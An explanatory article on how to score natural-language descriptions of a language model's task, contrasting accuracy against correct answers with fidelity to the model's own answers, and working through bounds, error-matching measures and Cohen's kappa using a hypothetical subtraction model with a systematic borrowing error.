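# Scoring descriptions of a language model's task: correct answers or the model's own answers

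## How a task description is scored by carrying it out

A language model takes text as input and returns text. Many of the tasks people give it follow a rule that maps inputs to outputs, such as turning an English noun into its plural or labelling a film review "positive" or "negative". A *description* states such a rule in natural language. People write descriptions to tell a model what to do. Researchers also want descriptions of what a model already does, for example when it has learned a task from examples and nobody has stated the rule. The *described model* is the model whose behaviour the description is about.

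A direct way to judge a description of a model's task is to follow it on new inputs and compare the results with a target. The target can be the correct answers, which favours descriptions of the intended task, or the model's own answers, mistakes included, which favours descriptions of what the model does. The same description can score well against one target and badly against the other.

### Describe, execute, compare

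A *describer*, who may be a person or a model, sees a few input-output pairs and writes down the rule that seems to connect them. An *executor*, which may be a person, a language model or an ordinary program, then receives the description with a new input and returns an output. The description's score is the fraction of test inputs for which the executor's output matches the target.

Suppose the describer receives "cat → cats" and "house → houses" and writes "Give the plural of the word". The executor receives that sentence and the word "dog", and outputs "dogs". If the target is also "dogs", the description scores one match.

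The test inputs must be new to the describer, because otherwise a description that only listed the example pairs would score perfectly. The executor must not see those pairs, because a capable language model can often infer a task from examples alone, and the score would then reflect the examples. The evaluator must also decide what counts as a match. For arithmetic the two numbers must be equal, but for a synonym or a translation several answers may be acceptable.

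### Why results replaced wording

Researchers usually grade generated text by comparing it with a human-written reference. This works badly when many different texts do the same job, a problem that researchers generating database queries and computer programs ran into before it came up for task descriptions.

Zhong, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *Seq2SQL*, trained a network to turn questions into database queries. Two queries that list the same conditions in a different order return the same rows, but an exact comparison of their text marks one of them wrong. They therefore ran each query and reported the share that returned the correct result, which they called "execution accuracy". They noted that a query that doesn't correspond to the question can still return the right result on the database at hand, so they reported the text comparison as well.

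Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) made a similar argument about programs in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They wrote 164 programming problems with unit tests, which run a program on set inputs and check its output. They also computed BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a text shares with a reference. The BLEU scores of working and failing programs overlapped heavily, and failing programs often scored higher.

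A task description is like a program in that it can be run. "Give the plural" and "Turn the noun into the form used for more than one" share few words but produce the same outputs. Adding "not" to a correct instruction makes it wrong, though only one word has changed.

### Instruction induction

*Instruction Induction* (2022) extended execution accuracy to natural-language descriptions. Honovich, Shaham and colleagues asked whether a language model that can perform a task from a few examples can also describe the task in words. They assembled 24 tasks, including extracting the first letter of a word, translation, sentiment analysis and subtraction, and split each task's data into one set for writing instructions and another for testing them.

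The describer's prompt said that a friend had received an instruction and five inputs and had written an output for each. It listed the five input-output pairs and ended with the words "The instruction was", leaving the model to complete the sentence. Honovich and colleagues repeated this with 100 different samples of five pairs, which gave 100 instructions per task from each describer. They tested every instruction on held-out inputs, 100 of them for most tasks, so a typical task took 10,000 executions per describer. The executor was always the largest version of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model with additional training to follow instructions. It saw only the instruction and one input each time.

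A raw score from this set-up is hard to interpret, because a perfect instruction can still score poorly if the executor cannot do the task. Honovich and colleagues therefore scored human-written instructions in the same way. A control group of annotators saw the same five pairs and the same puzzle as the models, and their instructions served as the human reference. A separate group wrote instructions that the researchers checked by hand, discarding the wrong ones. The scores of these verified instructions served as an approximate ceiling. On some tasks the control group's instructions scored above the verified ones, which the researchers attributed to variation in the executor.

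The largest InstructGPT was again the best describer of 2022. Its instructions reached an average execution accuracy of 43.6, which is 65.7 per cent of the human control group's 66.4. The original GPT-3, which is the same size but lacks the instruction training, reached 6.5, and none of the smaller models got above 8.8. Wrong instructions can account for only part of the gap between the control group's 66.4 and 100, because about 92 per cent of its instructions were correct by the researchers' manual count (a plain average of the figures for the 24 tasks). The rest of the gap must come mainly from the executor and from strict matching of answers.

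The study also scored wording with BERTScore, which compares two texts using the numerical representations a language model assigns to their words. This again showed the weakness of reference texts. GPT-3 often produced uninformative sentences such as "Write an output for every input". Their BERTScore was inflated because they are phrased as instructions and so overlap with the references, but their execution accuracy was typically very low. In the antonym task, 60 per cent of InstructGPT's instructions were "Reverse the input", which a charitable reader might take to mean reversing the meaning, but the executor reversed the letters.

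Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, used the same score to search for instructions. In their method, a language model proposes many candidate instructions, a model carries out each one on sample inputs, and the method keeps the one that scores highest against the correct outputs. When InstructGPT carried out the instructions, the selected ones matched or outperformed human-written ones on all 24 tasks.

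The finding that only one model could write usable instructions is now dated. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) uses Llama-3.1-405B as a routine tool to work out each task from examples and write about 200 prompts per task for smaller models. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) introduces a method that induces an instruction from example questions without their outputs, using a strategy that a model writes for each question.

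A model that can do a task may still be unable to state it. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, gave four open models from 2024 and early 2025 between 100 and 200 labelled examples of an artificial yes-or-no rule, enough to determine the rule uniquely. When the models answered new questions directly, they were right 67 to 83 per cent of the time. When Liu and colleagues applied the rules the models stated, accuracy was 50 to 63 per cent, and guessing would achieve 50 per cent. Supplying the true rule gave much higher accuracy, so difficulty in following rules does not explain the gap.

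In a paired comparison, a model's stated rule gave the opposite answer on 32 to 39 per cent of the questions that the model had answered correctly on its own. The stated rules were therefore poor descriptions of both the task and the models' own answers. This matters for the choice of target, because an average score against the correct answers measures only how well a rule describes the task.

### Gold accuracy and fidelity

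To keep the two comparisons apart, it helps to name three functions of an input x:

- h(x) is the correct answer, or *gold label*: the answer that counts as correct whatever the described model outputs.
- M(x) is the described model's answer.
- D(x) is the answer that the executor obtains by applying the description.

With n test inputs, the two scores are

gold accuracy = (number of inputs with D(x) = h(x)) / n

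fidelity = (number of inputs with D(x) = M(x)) / n

Gold accuracy is what the instruction induction literature calls execution accuracy. Its formula does not include M, and Honovich and colleagues had no described model, since their pairs came from datasets with correct outputs. The formula for fidelity does not include h, so an evaluator can compute it for a task on which nobody knows the correct answers, as long as the described model is available to answer the test inputs.

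One can choose the pairs the describer sees separately from the answers used for scoring. For example, one can show the describer the model's own answers and score its description against gold labels, or do the reverse. A low score may then mean only that the describer saw different answers from the ones used for scoring.

D depends on the executor as well as the description. Executors make mistakes of their own and can underuse the description. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) found in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* that, on regression problems, language models make too little use of highly specific descriptions when they answer without reasoning.

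Fidelity has a longer history in research on explanations, where the related concept is *simulatability*, or how well an observer who has an explanation can predict the model's outputs. That literature calls the executor a simulator or predictor. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how simulatability differs from correctness. A model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader of the explanation will expect the model to answer "yes" when asked whether penguins can fly. If it does, the reader's prediction is correct even though the model's answer is false.

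Chen and colleagues measured the share of new questions on which people's inference from the explanation matched the model's answer. They left out questions on which the explanation implied no answer, whereas fidelity as defined above counts every test input. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the share was around 80 per cent on tasks with two possible answers, where chance is 50. To check that the measure separated good explanations from bad, they made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, and the share fell from 83.4 to 38.2 per cent. The measure did not correlate with plausibility, meaning how factually correct and coherent people found the explanation. A description that people judge to be good may therefore be of little use for predicting what the model will do, which is one more reason to carry descriptions out instead of reading them.

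Early studies of simulatability used human observers. Such studies are expensive, so later ones often use language models instead. However, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found evidence that these models can score well by solving the task directly, with little help from the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports tests with both kinds of observer. The observer can also be code, as in one of the experiments in *Self-CTRL* by Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026).

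That experiment scored the same descriptions against both targets. A language model learned to produce sequences of heads and tails for 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. For 40 of the coins, its initial training included only example sequences, not the probability. Pres and colleagues asked it to state the probability for each coin, then compared its answers with the frequency of heads in its own sequences and with the true probability. They measured agreement by R², where 1 is perfect and a negative value is worse than giving the average for every coin. At first, R² was −0.23 against the model's own sequences and −0.40 against the truth. After further training that rewarded statements for predicting the model's own sequences, the values were 0.65 and 0.60. Both rose because the model's sequences followed the true probabilities fairly closely. The choice of target matters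 much more for a model that makes systematic mistakes.

### A running example

A hypothetical model does two-digit subtraction reliably except when the upper number ends in 0. Then it usually copies the lower number's units digit into the units place and doesn't borrow from the tens. For 50 − 17, it writes 7 in the units place and 5 − 1 = 4 in the tens place, which gives 47 instead of 33.

Three descriptions compete:

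- **Description A:** "Subtract the second number from the first."
- **Description B:** "Subtract the second number from the first, but when the upper units digit is 0, write the lower units digit without borrowing."
- **Description C:** "Subtract the second number from the first, but when the upper units digit is 0, write 0 in the units place without borrowing."

If the executor applies each description exactly as written, two sample inputs give these answers:

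| Input | h (correct) | M (model) | D under A | D under B | D under C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 − 28 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 50 − 17 | 33 | 47 | 33 | 47 | 40 |

Description A states the intended task, and description B states the model's mistake. Description C correctly locates the mistake at the zeros but misdescribes it. The model's answer to 50 − 17 differs from the correct answer, so no description can match both.

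Students make errors of this type too. Brown and VanLehn describe diagnostic programs that analysed the work of thousands of students and produced an extensive catalogue of precisely defined "bugs" in column subtraction. Description A is word for word the instruction that Honovich and colleagues list for their subtraction task. Given five worked examples of that task, GPT-3 answered 69 per cent of new subtractions correctly. The instruction describes the task completely but gives no information about the wrong answers GPT-3 gave to the other 31 per cent.

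A describer can easily miss the rule for zeros. Pairs such as 64 − 28 = 36 fit A, B and C equally well. If the units digits of the upper numbers are evenly spread, there is about a 59 per cent chance that none of the upper numbers in five randomly chosen pairs ends in 0. A describer who sees only those five pairs has no reason to write anything but A.

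## Why a description cannot always match both the correct answers and the model

The hypothetical subtraction model gets 50 − 17 wrong, so no description can match both the correct answer and the model's answer on that input. The same is true of every other input the model gets wrong. When the model is right, the two answers are the same, so a description that matches one also matches the other.

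For an input drawn at random from the test set, gold accuracy is s = P(D = h), fidelity is f = P(D = M), and the model's own accuracy is a = P(M = h).

Only inputs that the model gets wrong can make s and f differ, and these inputs are a share 1 − a of the test set. The two scores therefore never differ by more than the model's error rate:

|s − f| ≤ 1 − a

A description can score 100 per cent on both gold accuracy and fidelity only if the model makes no mistakes. For any description, the two scores differ by at most two points if the model is right 98 per cent of the time, but they can differ by as much as 40 points if it is right 60 per cent of the time.

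### The fidelity-accuracy dilemma

Researchers met this conflict before language models, in work on *rule extraction*. A neural network stores what it has learned in many numerical connections, which people cannot read. From the end of the 1980s, researchers tried to turn trained networks into if-then rules or decision trees that people could follow. Both are descriptions in a formal language that a computer can apply exactly, so the executor adds no errors.

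Craven and Shavlik presented TREPAN in the mid-1990s in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN generates inputs, has the network classify them, and grows a decision tree to match the network's answers. Craven and Shavlik measured how often each tree gave the correct answer (gold accuracy) and how often it gave the same answer as the network (fidelity).

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, warned that the full potential of neural networks might go unrealised without some way to explain them. They proposed four criteria for judging extracted rules, which later authors call FACC after the initials:

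- **Fidelity:** how often the rules agree with the network.
- **Accuracy:** how often the rules give the correct answer on new examples.
- **Consistency:** whether rules from different training sessions classify the test examples in the same way.
- **Comprehensibility:** how easily people can read the rules, which researchers measure by counting the rules and the conditions in each.

The framework treats all four as desirable, and for some years nobody pointed out that the first two can conflict. Then Zhou, Jiang and Chen (2003) built a method for extracting rules from ensembles, which are groups of networks that make predictions together. The rules agreed well with the ensemble under some settings and predicted the correct answers better than the ensemble did under others.

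The 2003 experiment left open which settings to prefer. Zhi-Hua Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, took up that question and named the problem the "fidelity-accuracy dilemma". Suppose someone adds to the test set one example that the network gets wrong, then adjusts the rules to cover it. The rules lose accuracy if they give the network's answer and lose fidelity if they give the correct one. Zhou noted that several research groups had extracted rules that generalised better than the original networks. Raising the fidelity of such rules to 100 per cent would lower their accuracy to the network's level.

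Zhou argued that researchers had confused two goals. One is to find an accurate and readable classifier, using the network only as a tool. Zhou called this rule extraction *using* neural networks and said that fidelity should not be used to judge the result. The other is to understand how a trained network works, which he called rule extraction *for* neural networks. Here he dropped accuracy as a criterion, and even considered it undesirable for the rules to be more accurate than the network, because such rules cannot show how the network actually works. Consistency and comprehensibility are criteria for both goals.

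Security researchers made a similar distinction when studying attackers who copy a model by sending it queries. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) observed in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* that accuracy and fidelity conflict whenever the copied model is imperfect, because a faithful copy should repeat that model's errors.

Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, restated Zhou's argument for explainable AI, where a "black box" is an opaque model and a "white box" is a readable approximation of it. Bewley complained that many researchers still judged white boxes by an ad hoc mix of metrics, some of them conflicting. Bewley agreed with Zhou that people should optimise for accuracy if they intend to replace the black box and for fidelity if they intend to keep using it, with no coherent halfway point. In the second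 case, Bewley called a white box that outperforms the black box "an actively bad result" because it may hide the black box's limitations. Description A in the subtraction example could mislead in this way, because a person who relied on it would expect the model to answer 33 to 50 − 17.

Fidelity remains a standard measure. *Unifying VXAI*, a 2025 review of evaluation methods for explainable AI, lists 34 works that compare a surrogate's outputs with the original model's, starting with the survey by Andrews and colleagues. For language models, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes a simulatability test, which belongs on Zhou's "for" side. An explanation passes if an observer predicts the model's answers to related questions better with it than without it.

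Zhou and Bewley are right that the two goals need different scores, but improving one score does not always lower the other. The scores conflict only on inputs that the model gets wrong. On all other inputs, correcting the description raises both. Craven and Shavlik built their trees to agree with networks, yet on all four of their tasks these trees were more accurate than trees that two conventional algorithms had learned directly from the data. For heart disease, TREPAN's trees were right on 81.8 per cent of test examples, against 71.0 and 74.6 per cent for the conventional ones. The advantage was statistically significant on three of the four tasks. The conflict matters more once the description already matches the model on most of the inputs that the model gets right.

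### Bounds on fidelity

If an evaluator knows how accurate the model and the description are, simple counting limits what the fidelity can be.

The model and the description agree whenever both are right, so they can disagree only on inputs where at least one is wrong. The model is wrong on a share 1 − a of inputs and the description on a share 1 − s, so they disagree on at most (1 − a) + (1 − s) of inputs. The lower limit on fidelity is therefore a + s − 1.

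The upper limit comes from the difference between the two accuracies. If the model is right on 90 per cent of inputs and the description on 93, then on at least 3 per cent the description is right and the model is wrong. They must disagree there. In general they disagree on at least |a − s| of the inputs. Putting the two limits together gives

a + s − 1 ≤ f ≤ 1 − |a − s|

When a + s is below 1, the left-hand side is negative and the lower limit is simply zero.

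Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) published closely related limits in *Beyond accuracy*, a study of how people and neural networks recognise objects. They counted two observers as agreeing on an image when both were right or both were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed. Their upper limit is the same as the one above, but their lower limit is |a + s − 1|. On a task with only two possible answers, two wrong answers are always identical, so their limits also apply to fidelity.

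A description that is always correct has s = 1. Both limits then equal a, so its fidelity is exactly the model's accuracy. If the model is right 98 per cent of the time, a plain statement of the intended task has 98 per cent fidelity but reproduces none of the model's mistakes. A description that reproduced half of the mistakes and matched the model everywhere else would have 99 per cent fidelity. Because the difference is only one percentage point, some measures of agreement cover only the mistakes.

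Conversely, a description with perfect fidelity must have a gold accuracy of exactly a, the model's own accuracy. This is Zhou's point about lowering the rules to the network's level.

Model accuracy, a, is therefore a useful benchmark for fidelity, f. A description that reproduces none of the model's mistakes can match the model only on inputs that the model gets right, so its fidelity cannot exceed a. If f is greater than a, the description must reproduce the model's wrong answer on at least f − a of all inputs. Fidelity below a does not show whether the description reproduces any mistakes, because a description can reproduce some and fail to match a larger number of the model's correct answers.

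Applied to the figures that Craven and Shavlik reported for TREPAN, the bounds give the following ranges, in per cent:

| Task | Network accuracy (a) | Tree accuracy (s) | Possible fidelity | Measured fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 81.8 | 66.3 to 97.3 | 94.1 |
| Promoters | 90.6 | 87.6 | 78.2 to 97.0 | 85.7 |
| Protein coding | 94.1 | 91.4 | 85.5 to 97.3 | 92.4 |
| Voting | 92.2 | 90.8 | 83.0 to 98.6 | 95.9 |

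All four measured values fall inside their ranges, as they must. The ranges are wide, so the two accuracies alone are a poor guide to how well a tree imitates its network. Comparing fidelity with network accuracy is more informative. On the heart disease data, fidelity exceeds network accuracy by 9.6 points, so the trees reproduced the networks' mistakes on at least 9.6 per cent of the test examples, out of the 15.5 per cent that the networks got wrong. On the voting records, the trees reproduced mistakes on at least 3.7 per cent of the test examples, out of the 7.8 per cent that the networks got wrong.

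On the two DNA tasks, the trees' fidelity to the networks is lower than the networks' accuracy. For promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell begins to read a gene, the trees agreed with the networks on 85.7 per cent of examples, while a tree that always gave the correct answer would have agreed on 90.6 per cent. The promoter trees also matched the correct answers more often than they matched the networks they were built to imitate.

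### Scores that do not count matches

The bounds apply to scores that count matching answers, and they can fail for other scores. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. Measured by R², as in the coin experiment, the formula scored 0.92 against the network's predictions but only 0.67 against the true costs. The network scored 0.87 against the true costs, and a linear formula fitted directly to them scored 0.78. If R² behaved like a share of matching answers, the first formula's two scores could differ by at most 1 − 0.87 = 0.13, but they differed by 0.25. This result comes from one dataset, and Eshbaugh gives no margin of error, but it is enough to show that the limit does not apply to R².

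Eshbaugh also trained a network to predict house prices, using only districts in the middle 80 per cent of the income range. A linear formula approximated the network about equally well in that range and in the richest tenth of districts, with an R² of roughly 0.65 in each. Yet the formula predicted the true prices worse than the network did in the middle range and better than the network did in the richest districts.

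Bewley's main addition to Zhou's argument concerns agents that take a series of actions, for which a copy's near-perfect agreement with the original on single actions guarantees little about the outcome. A driving program has no gold label for each turn of the wheel, so evaluators judge it by the whole drive, for example by how often it crashes. A copy that departs slightly from the original at one moment ends up in a slightly different position, where it may depart further. In one experiment Bewley describes, researchers trained decision trees to imitate driving programs. The largest trees chose the same action as the original more than 99.9 per cent of the time on unseen test data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as effective at avoiding crashes.

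### The subtraction example on 1,000 items

Single-answer tasks such as subtraction avoid these complications, and the three descriptions of the subtraction model can now be scored. Suppose the model gets 100 of 1,000 subtractions wrong, so its accuracy is 90 per cent.

In 70 of the 1,000 items, the upper number ends in 0 and the lower number does not. The model copies the lower units digit on 60 of these and subtracts correctly on the other 10. Its remaining 40 mistakes are scattered over the other 930 items and follow no rule. The executor again applies each description exactly as written. The table shows which target each description matches:

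| Items | Number | A: subtract | B: copy the lower digit at zeros | C: write 0 at zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero items, model shows the fault | 60 | correct answer only | model only | neither |
| Zero items, model is right | 10 | both | neither | neither |
| Other items, model is wrong | 40 | correct answer only | correct answer only | correct answer only |
| Other items, model is right | 890 | both | both | both |
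| **Gold accuracy** | 1,000 | **100%** | **93%** | **93%** |
| **Fidelity** | 1,000 | **90%** | **95%** | **89%** |

A has the highest gold accuracy because it describes the intended task. B and C each lose 70 items because both give a wrong answer whenever the upper number ends in 0 and the lower one does not. They tie even though B correctly describes what the model does on these items and C describes it incorrectly. An evaluator with only the gold labels would therefore have no reason to prefer B to C.

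B ranks first on fidelity, A second and C last. Compared with A, B gains the 60 items on which the model shows the fault and loses the 10 on which it subtracts correctly, a net gain of 50. C loses the same 10 and gains none, so it falls just below A. C gets no credit for correctly stating that the model goes wrong at zeros, which A does not mention, because fidelity counts only items on which the predicted answer matches the model's.

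Under the bounds, a description with 93 per cent gold accuracy can have any fidelity from 83 to 97 per cent, and B and C both lie in that range. To reach 97 per cent, a description would have to make all 70 of its errors on items where the model makes the same error. B falls short because of the 10 zero items that the model got right.

B's lead over A also depends on how regularly the fault occurs. If the model had copied the digit on only 30 of the 70 zero items and subtracted correctly on the other 40, B would match the model's answers on those 30 items and A would match them on the 40. A would then have 93 per cent fidelity and B 92 per cent, although the fault that B describes would still account for 30 of the model's 70 mistakes.

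## Measuring agreement with the model's mistakes

As the last variation of the subtraction example showed, fidelity can rank description A above description B even when only B reproduces any of the model's mistakes. This happens because fidelity averages over all test inputs, and the model gets most of them right. To find out whether a description captures the mistakes, an evaluator needs to measure agreement on them separately or correct for how often the description and the model agree because both are right.

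Unlike fidelity, all of these measures need gold labels, because without them nobody can tell which answers are mistakes. Five counts are enough to calculate them when each answer is a single choice. For the original version of the example, with 100 mistakes in 1,000 items, the counts are:

| Outcome | A: subtract | B: copy the lower digit at zeros | C: write 0 at zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 900 | 890 | 890 |
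| Model right, description wrong | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Model wrong, description right | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 0 | 0 | 60 |

B and C differ only in the last two rows. A measure that adds those rows together cannot tell B from C.

### Error match rate and false error rate

The *error match rate* is the share of the model's mistakes that the description reproduces exactly:

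error match rate = (number of inputs with D(x) = M(x) ≠ h(x)) / (number of inputs with M(x) ≠ h(x))

The *false error rate* covers the inputs that the model gets right. It is the share of them on which the description gives a wrong answer:

false error rate = (number of inputs with M(x) = h(x) ≠ D(x)) / (number of inputs with M(x) = h(x))

A scores 0 per cent on both measures, since it never gives a wrong answer. B reproduces 60 of the 100 mistakes and gives a wrong answer on 10 of the 900 items that the model gets right, so its error match rate is 60 per cent and its false error rate is 1.1 per cent. C has the same false error rate as B, but its error match rate is 0 per cent because it never predicts the wrong answer that the model gives.

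An evaluator has to report the error match rate and the false error rate together, because a description can raise the first by predicting mistakes everywhere. The instruction "Always write the lower units digit without borrowing" reproduces the same 60 mistakes as B, so its error match rate is at least 60 per cent. But it also gives a wrong answer to nearly every subtraction that the model gets right, so its false error rate is above 90 per cent. On a yes-or-no task, a description that always gives the opposite of the correct answer has an error match rate of 100 per cent.

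Fidelity is a weighted average of the two rates, with the model's accuracy a as the weight:

fidelity = a × (1 − false error rate) + (1 − a) × error match rate

For B this gives 0.9 × 0.989 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.95, as before. A plain statement of the intended task has fidelity a. By the formula, a description of the model's faults has higher fidelity than that exactly when its error match rate is more than a / (1 − a) times its false error rate. That factor is 9 for a model that is right 90 per cent of the time and 49 for one that is right 98 per cent of the time. In the variation where B fell behind A, B's error match rate was 43 per cent, ten times its false error rate of 4.3 per cent, but the model was right 93 per cent of the time, so B needed a factor of more than 13.

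When the model is accurate, the error match rate is calculated from few items and is therefore imprecise. With 60 matches among 100 mistakes, a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 50 to 69 per cent. If the model made only 20 mistakes in 1,000 items and the description reproduced 12 of them, the interval would run from about 39 to 78 per cent. The rate also includes chance matches. On a task with few possible answers, a description that is wrong for unrelated reasons will sometimes give the same wrong answer as the model.

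### Agreement when both are wrong

One way to allow for luck is to look only at inputs where both sides are wrong and ask how often their wrong answers coincide:

agreement when both are wrong = (both wrong, same answer) / (both wrong)

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* to compare pairs of language models on multiple-choice questions. They chose it to study errors alone, since two accurate models agree on many questions because both are right.

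The measure's chance level is the probability that two wrong answers would match if each side picked at random among the wrong options. For a question with K options, this is 1/(K − 1), or one third for four options. When questions have different numbers of options, the evaluator averages 1/(K − 1) over the questions. One of the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues studied has questions with 3 to 10 options, mostly 10, and a chance level of 0.127. With two options, the chance level is 1 because there is only one wrong answer, so the measure is useless for yes-or-no tasks.

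The agreement is 60 out of 60 for B and 0 out of 60 for C, so the measure distinguishes the description that states the fault correctly from the one that misstates it. The measure is undefined for A because A is never wrong.

B's perfect score doesn't reflect the 40 mistakes that B misses. The description "Subtract the second number from the first, except that 50 − 17 is 47" would also score 100 per cent if 50 − 17 appeared once in the test set, but its error match rate would be 1 per cent. Someone writing a description can always keep its score high by including only the mistakes they are surest the model makes.

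*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares models using a measure that closes this gap. The numerator is the same, but the denominator includes every case in which at least one side is wrong, so missed mistakes and false errors both lower the score. Applied to descriptions, it gives B 60 / (60 + 40 + 10), or 55 per cent. A and C both score 0, and the description that mentions only 50 − 17 scores 1 per cent. The single number doesn't show which kind of failure lowered it. Forty missed mistakes and forty false errors have the same effect on the denominator, though a person relying on the description might care much more about one than the other.

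### Error consistency

Geirhos and colleagues reasoned that two systems with the same strategy for recognising objects should make mistakes on the same images. Their measure, *error consistency*, therefore compares only which images each system gets right and which it gets wrong.

It starts from the observed overlap, the share of inputs on which both sides are right or both are wrong. Two accurate systems will overlap a great deal even if their errors have nothing to do with each other, so Geirhos and colleagues worked out the overlap to expect from independent systems. If the model has accuracy a and the description has gold accuracy s, both are right by chance with probability as and both are wrong by chance with probability (1 − a)(1 − s). Hence:

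observed overlap = (both right + both wrong) / n

expected overlap = as + (1 − a)(1 − s)

κ = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

The last formula is *Cohen's kappa*, which social scientists have long used to measure agreement between human raters. It divides the overlap beyond chance by the maximum possible overlap beyond chance. A value of 1 means the two sides make mistakes on exactly the same inputs, 0 means their mistakes overlap as much as those of independent systems would, and a negative value means they overlap less than that.

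For description B the steps are:

- observed overlap = (890 + 60) / 1,000 = 0.95
- expected overlap = 0.90 × 0.93 + 0.10 × 0.07 = 0.844
- κ = (0.95 − 0.844) / (1 − 0.844) = 0.106 / 0.156 = 0.68

C is right and wrong on the same items as B, so its kappa is also 0.68, although it predicts none of the model's wrong answers. For A, the observed overlap is 0.90 and the expected overlap is 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90, so kappa is 0.

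Error consistency thus measures whether a description locates the mistakes. This is useful because C's fidelity is no higher for placing the fault at the zeros. But a high error consistency is not evidence that a description states the faulty rule correctly. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, illustrate the same weakness with two image classifiers of nearly equal accuracy. One mistakes bears for cats and the other mistakes them for books, but error consistency treats these mistakes alike.

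Their remedy, *misclassification agreement*, applies Cohen's kappa to only the inputs that both systems get wrong. It refines agreement when both are wrong by estimating the chance level from how often each system gives each label, instead of assuming that all wrong answers are equally likely. Suppose a model sorts customer messages into many categories, and the model and the description each put 80 per cent of the inputs they both get wrong under "other" and 20 per cent under "billing". Independent choices would then coincide with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. An observed agreement of 68 per cent would be far above 1/(K − 1), the chance level for equally likely wrong answers, but the misclassification agreement would be 0. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) uses this measure alongside error consistency for the same reason.

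Misclassification agreement still doesn't count the mistakes that a description misses. It also requires labels that mean the same thing across inputs. The label "Other" does, but numerical answers and multiple-choice letters don't. For example, 47 is a wrong answer to 50 − 17 but the right answer to 60 − 13, and option (b) in one question is unrelated to option (b) in the next.

A description can have perfect error consistency with the model, and even reproduce every answer, without stating how the model arrives at those answers. Geirhos and colleagues call similar errors a necessary but not sufficient condition for a similar strategy, and give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting algorithms that always return the same list but use different steps.

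### Zeros, ceilings and noise

A's kappa of 0 follows from the formula and is not evidence against A. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that if exactly one of two systems is perfect, their error consistency is 0 whatever the accuracy of the other. A description that is always correct can never be wrong together with the model, so the observed overlap is the model's accuracy a. With s = 1, the expected overlap is also a, so the difference is always zero. If both sides are perfect, the formula divides zero by zero and kappa is undefined.

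Instruction induction aims for a description that is always correct. Such a description has a kappa of 0 whether the model is right 60 per cent of the time, when the description predicts the model's answers poorly, or 99.9 per cent of the time, when it predicts them very well. In the second case, the usual reading of zero as "no more agreement than chance" would be misleading. The zero shows only that the description reproduces none of the model's mistakes, which follows from its perfect gold accuracy.

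A related limit affects descriptions that are nearly always correct. Kappa can reach 1 only if the two accuracies are equal, because the overlap, like fidelity, cannot exceed 1 − |a − s|. With a = 0.90 and B's gold accuracy of 0.93, the highest possible kappa is 0.81, so B's 0.68 is closer to the maximum than it looks. Suppose another description has a gold accuracy of 99 per cent, and all ten of its wrong answers fall on mistakes of the model. It makes no false errors, yet its kappa is only 0.17. An evaluator who compared kappas without looking at accuracies might discard it as noise, even though it reproduces a small but real part of the model's faults.

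Klein and colleagues also offer a more intuitive reading of kappa. They imagine a second system that, with some probability, copies the first one's result (whether its answer is right or wrong) and otherwise responds independently. When the two systems are equally accurate, kappa equals the probability of copying. A kappa of 0.5 then means that the second system behaves as if it copied half of the first one's results.

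When the accuracies differ, kappa is the copying probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the mismatch:

κ = p(copy) × [1 − a² − (1 − a)²] / [1 − as − (1 − a)(1 − s)]

For B the factor is 0.18 / 0.156 = 1.15, so a kappa of 0.68 corresponds to a copying probability of 0.59. The first table gives the same number without kappa. B is wrong on 60 per cent of the items that the model gets wrong and on 1.1 per cent of those it gets right, a difference of 58.9 percentage points. The two methods agree because, in the copying model, independent responses produce errors at the same rate whether the model is right or wrong, so subtracting the second rate from the first leaves only the copied errors. For B, whose wrong answers all match the model's when both are wrong, the copying probability is therefore the error match rate minus the false error rate. For C it is also 0.59, because copying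 here concerns only whether an answer is right or wrong.

The factor disappears if the described model is wrong as often as it is right, which is one argument for a balanced test set.

Kappa is also noisy. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of systems with a true error consistency of 0.5 and found that, with 400 test items, the 95 per cent confidence intervals spanned about 0.2. Intervals are wider when the systems are almost always right or almost always wrong. With few items, the estimates are also too low on average, because one of the systems may make no errors in a small sample, which makes kappa zero. As a rule of thumb, they recommend at least 1,000 items and accuracy of around 75 per cent, and no higher than 90 per cent.

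The subtraction example is borderline by that advice. With 1,000 items, the usual large-sample formula gives an interval of roughly 0.60 to 0.76 for B's kappa, so a rival description with a kappa of 0.63 could easily be as good. Klein and colleagues computed intervals for a published ranking of 52 image-recognition models by their error consistency with people, and found that every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours. The broad finding that people resemble one another more than the models resemble people still held.

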